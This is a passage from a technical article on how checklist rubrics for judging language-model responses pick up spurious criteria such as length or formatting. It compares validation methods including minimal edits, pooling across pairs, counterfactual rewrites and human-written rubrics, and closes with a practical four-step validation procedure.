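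The two responses in a pair nearly always differ in length but rarely in something like whether they cite a source, so a model comparing them will keep finding differences in length. Headings, lists and length also tend to go together, so one accidental difference can produce several criteria.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *RubricBench* partly from pairs whose rejected response was at least 1.5 times as long as the chosen one, better formatted or more confident in tone. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini picked the better response in 40.2% of the benchmark's pairs and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 38.8%. Both did worse than guessing, which suggests that something misled them systematically. These stylistic features are the likely cause, although the team also selected pairs for complex prompts and faulty reasoning.

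Some criteria about length or formatting are worth keeping. The rice prompt set a limit of 50 words, so length matters there. The bias can also be against formatting, as in SibylSense, where the experts wrote plain paragraphs and the criteria came to penalise markdown.

### Putting a criterion on trial

Yang and colleagues test each proposed criterion by taking a response that satisfies it and making a minimal edit so that the response violates it. If a judge prefers the original to the edited version, the criterion seems to matter.

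This test alone can give the wrong answer. In one example, the prompt asks which of several numbers is prime, and the proposed criterion requires checking the options in at least two reasoning steps. The original response shows that the other numbers have factors and concludes that 29 is prime. Removing the two steps leaves only "Answer: (C)". The judge prefers the original because it explains the answer, and the number of steps is irrelevant.

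The method therefore adds a second pair, built in the opposite order. A model first writes the best response it can that violates the criterion, here a one-sentence explanation that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. It then edits that response to satisfy the criterion by splitting the explanation into two steps. The judge finds the two versions equally good, so the method rejects the criterion. A criterion is added to the rubric only if the judge prefers the response that satisfies it in both pairs.

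Both pairs help. The full method's average accuracy of 79.24% fell to 76.11% without the second pair and to 77.25% without the first.

Another experiment shows why reading a criterion isn't enough to judge it. A model added one plausible but harmful criterion to each of 200 reference rubrics from each of three benchmarks, and two other models had to identify the better rubric. On the HealthBench rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 40% of the time when it compared the rubrics' text and 91% when it compared responses written to fit them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 15% and 76% of the time, respectively. Adding a harmful criterion can evidently make a rubric look more thorough.

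Yang and colleagues also used RM-Bench, which has several versions of each response, to test the effect of style. They kept the better response concise and gave the worse one extra length or markdown. Accuracy generally fell, most sharply on chat and safety prompts. The full method lost less accuracy than direct generation or the version without the second pair. Direct generation creates rubrics from the prompt alone, so contrasting responses isn't the only source of this weakness. A long response can mention more of the things on a checklist.

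The paper supports the method with a formula for how much a new criterion c should improve a model's responses after training:

gain = (1 − p) × Δ

Among responses that satisfy the rest of the rubric, p is the share that already satisfy c, and Δ is how much better those are, on average, than the ones that violate c. If 90% already say to refrigerate the rice, and they are on average 30 points better than the other 10%, the gain is 3 points.

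In the formula, c can have a positive Δ without being the reason for the difference. For example, headings have a positive Δ if responses with headings happen to be more careful. The proof assumes that training makes the model produce more of the responses it already wrote with headings, which would still be the careful ones. A real model might instead learn to add headings to careless answers. The minimal edits are meant to prevent this mistake, because adding headings to a response doesn't make it more careful.

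The judge in these comparisons is also a language model. It is instructed not to treat extra length and formatting as benefits in themselves, but if it favours them anyway, a criterion based on an accidental difference can win both comparisons.

Tkachenko and colleagues use a test that requires fewer resources, the gap in pass rates between a strong model and a weak one. They remove criteria that clearly favour the weak model and those that a reviewing model flags as ones a weak or evasive answer could satisfy. In their first round, this cut the average rubric from 31.0 criteria to 26.7 and slightly raised its correlation with expert rubrics, from 0.395 to 0.408. But the sample responses come from just two models, so if the strong one always uses headings and the weak one never does, a criterion that rewards headings shows the largest possible gap.

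### Pooling many pairs

Another remedy is to look for criteria that hold across many prompts. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) does this to summarise a preference dataset as a short list of principles, called a constitution:

1. A language model looks at individual pairs and proposes principles that would explain the choices.
2. The method groups principles with similar meanings and keeps one from each group.
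3. A model checks whether each principle favours the chosen response, favours the rejected one or doesn't apply, for pairs across the dataset.
4. The method keeps the principles that do best.

An accidental difference found in one pair should do no better than chance at identifying the better response in other pairs, unless it recurs across them. However, *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) points out that the method's first step has to derive a general principle from a single pair. Pooling pairs only filters out bad principles from those that individual pairs have already suggested.

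Clifford and colleagues found that many of the resulting principles were so narrow that they applied to almost no pairs, or so vague that the judge had to decide what they meant. In their improved version, a model rewrites mediocre principles after seeing where they succeeded and failed, and the weakest are dropped early. On new pairs, majority-vote accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.6%.

Narrow principles are still hard to test. In most of these experiments, a principle needed no rewriting if, among 100 calibration pairs, it was right in at least 65% of those it applied to. A principle that applied to only five pairs had to be right in at least four, which would happen 19% of the time by coin flip.

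The main drawback of pooling, as with abstraction, is that the criteria are no longer specific to a prompt. "Refrigerate the rice within an hour" might apply to only one pair in a dataset of thousands, so pooling can't confirm it. Support Vector Rubrics recovers some of the lost detail by predicting which pooled criteria matter for each prompt, but it can choose only from criteria already in its bank.

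Pooling also keeps any bias that runs through the whole dataset. If raters usually chose the longer response, a principle that favours length will pass the test. That result is useful in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which aims partly to reveal raters' biases, but it is a fault in a checklist, because a property can predict what people chose without making a response better.

### Changing one property at a time

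The most direct way to distinguish a cause from features that merely occur with it is to change only the suspected cause. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues do this in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2025, first released in 2024) to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another. Unlike contrastive generation, their method uses counterfactuals in the strict sense.

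A language model first finds the words in a response that relate to one attribute, such as clarity or harmlessness. It then uses those words to rewrite the response, making the chosen response worse on that attribute or the rejected one better. With 15 attributes, each response gets 15 altered versions, and the reward model scores them all.

In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a user asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The reward model scores advice to revise bonding types and practise with a friend above a vague suggestion to read a book. Changing "bonding types" to "some things" lowers the first response's score, but it still scores above the second. They call this change a semifactual because it doesn't alter which response scores higher. If the advice is instead to copy from a friend, the first response scores below the second, so that change is a counterfactual.

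A semifactual doesn't show that an attribute is irrelevant. The vaguer exam advice was worse than the original and won only because its rival was so weak. Comparing the edited response with its own original, as Yang and colleagues do, is therefore a better test of a checklist criterion.

Changing "Don't" to "Do not" in the rice response should not affect its quality, but changing the storage place from the fridge to the counter should make it much worse. A checklist with seven questions would need 14 such edits, one in each direction for every question. That is manageable for one important prompt but a lot of work for 130,000.

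Some properties can't be changed alone. The vaguer exam advice, for example, is probably also less helpful, informative and clear, and all three are among the 15 attributes. Editing responses also can't correct a biased judge. If a reward model is biased toward long answers, lengthening a response will raise its score, and the experiment will correctly show that length causes the higher score. But testing whether length makes the response better for the user requires a judge without that bias.

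### Comparing with criteria that people wrote

People can provide an outside standard if they write their criteria without seeing the responses, because they have no accidental differences to copy. The annotators for RubricBench worked this way. Two people wrote yes/no questions for each prompt, and a senior reviewer merged their lists and kept only the criteria they agreed on. Most lists have four to six questions.

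Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave seven judge models either these human lists or rubrics that the models had written from the prompt. Accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with the human lists. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, went from 57.8% to 84.9%.

One prompt reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The human-written list requires the response to ask for the missing rate. The generated list checks the arithmetic, so it favours a response that assumes a rate of 3% over one that asks. The arithmetic criterion sounds sensible, and a reviewer reading quickly would probably accept it.

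The team also found that 54% to 76% of the generated criteria, depending on the method, matched nothing on the human list. The paper calls these hallucinations, which is too harsh because three of the five methods produced 13 to 15 criteria per prompt. Most of those would go unmatched even if they covered the whole human list once and added only reasonable extras. RocketEval gives a fairer comparison because it produced only 4.4 criteria on average, but 54% of them still matched nothing, and its rubrics covered only 35% of the human criteria.

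All of these generated rubrics came from the prompt alone. They show that a model can invent unnecessary criteria without seeing any responses, but they don't show whether contrasting good and bad responses makes the problem worse.

Tkachenko and colleagues provide a little evidence about the OpenRubrics writer, a model trained on contrastive rubrics. They scored responses from eight models with generated rubrics and with expert rubrics, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Across four benchmarks, the correlation was between 0.071 and 0.276 for the OpenRubrics writer and between 0.385 and 0.516 for their own method. The comparison is uneven because the OpenRubrics writer has 8 billion parameters and sees only the prompt, while their method used GPT-5.1, sample responses and, on two benchmarks, material from experts.

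Human-written rubrics have gaps too, and a generated rubric can agree with one only in part. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that generated health rubrics capture some of the general intent of human ones but miss their detailed clinical criteria. A generated rubric could therefore cover the same broad topics as an expert's but omit what a doctor would check first.

### A validation procedure

Someone who has a contrastive checklist and wants to use it could run four checks, starting with the cheapest.

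1. **Held-out pairs.** Collect about 20 pairs of responses that played no part in writing the checklist, from several different models. Have someone label the better response in each pair without seeing the checklist. Drop any criterion that favours the better response in fewer than 15 pairs, unless the prompt explicitly requires it.
2. **Style-matched pairs.** Repeat the test on pairs with similar length and formatting. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, a benchmark for judges of instruction-following, had one model write all the responses to each instruction. Annotators then removed pairs that still differed markedly in style or format. A cheaper option is to have a model rewrite both responses in the same format, then check that their content hasn't changed.
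3. **Deletion of single items.** Remove one criterion at a time and count how many pairs the remaining checklist gets right. If nothing changes, the criterion may be redundant. Two overlapping criteria can cover for each other, so delete only one before running the test again. This check is more informative than CDRRM's random deletions, which don't show what any particular criterion contributes.
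4. **Human review.** Give a reviewer the prompt and the criteria, but not the responses, and ask whether a good answer could fail each one. For a large dataset, a random sample of 200 criteria is enough to estimate the share of bad ones to within about 4 points if that share is near 10%.

The judge in these checks should be the one that will later use the checklist. Clifford and colleagues found that when two different models both judged that a principle applied, they chose the same response as the one it favoured only about 72% of the time. A single model asked twice chose the same response about 81% of the time.

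Suppose the rice pair had produced four criteria, with these invented results:

| Criterion | Held-out pairs favoured, of 20 | Style-matched pairs favoured, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response say to refrigerate the rice within about an hour? | 17 | 16 |
| Does it give a reason for its advice? | 15 | 15 |
| Is it more than 30 words long? | 16 | 0 |
| Is it free of exclamation marks? | 11 | not tested |

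The held-out pairs rule out the criterion about exclamation marks. The criterion about length passes that test but fails on the style-matched pairs, where it always gives both responses the same answer. Suppose the two remaining criteria together get 18 of the held-out pairs right. Removing the criterion about the fridge lowers that to 15, and removing only the one about reasons lowers it to 17. A difference of one pair is too small to decide whether the criterion about reasons should stay. A reviewer could keep it with a low weight because the user asked how to store the rice, not why.
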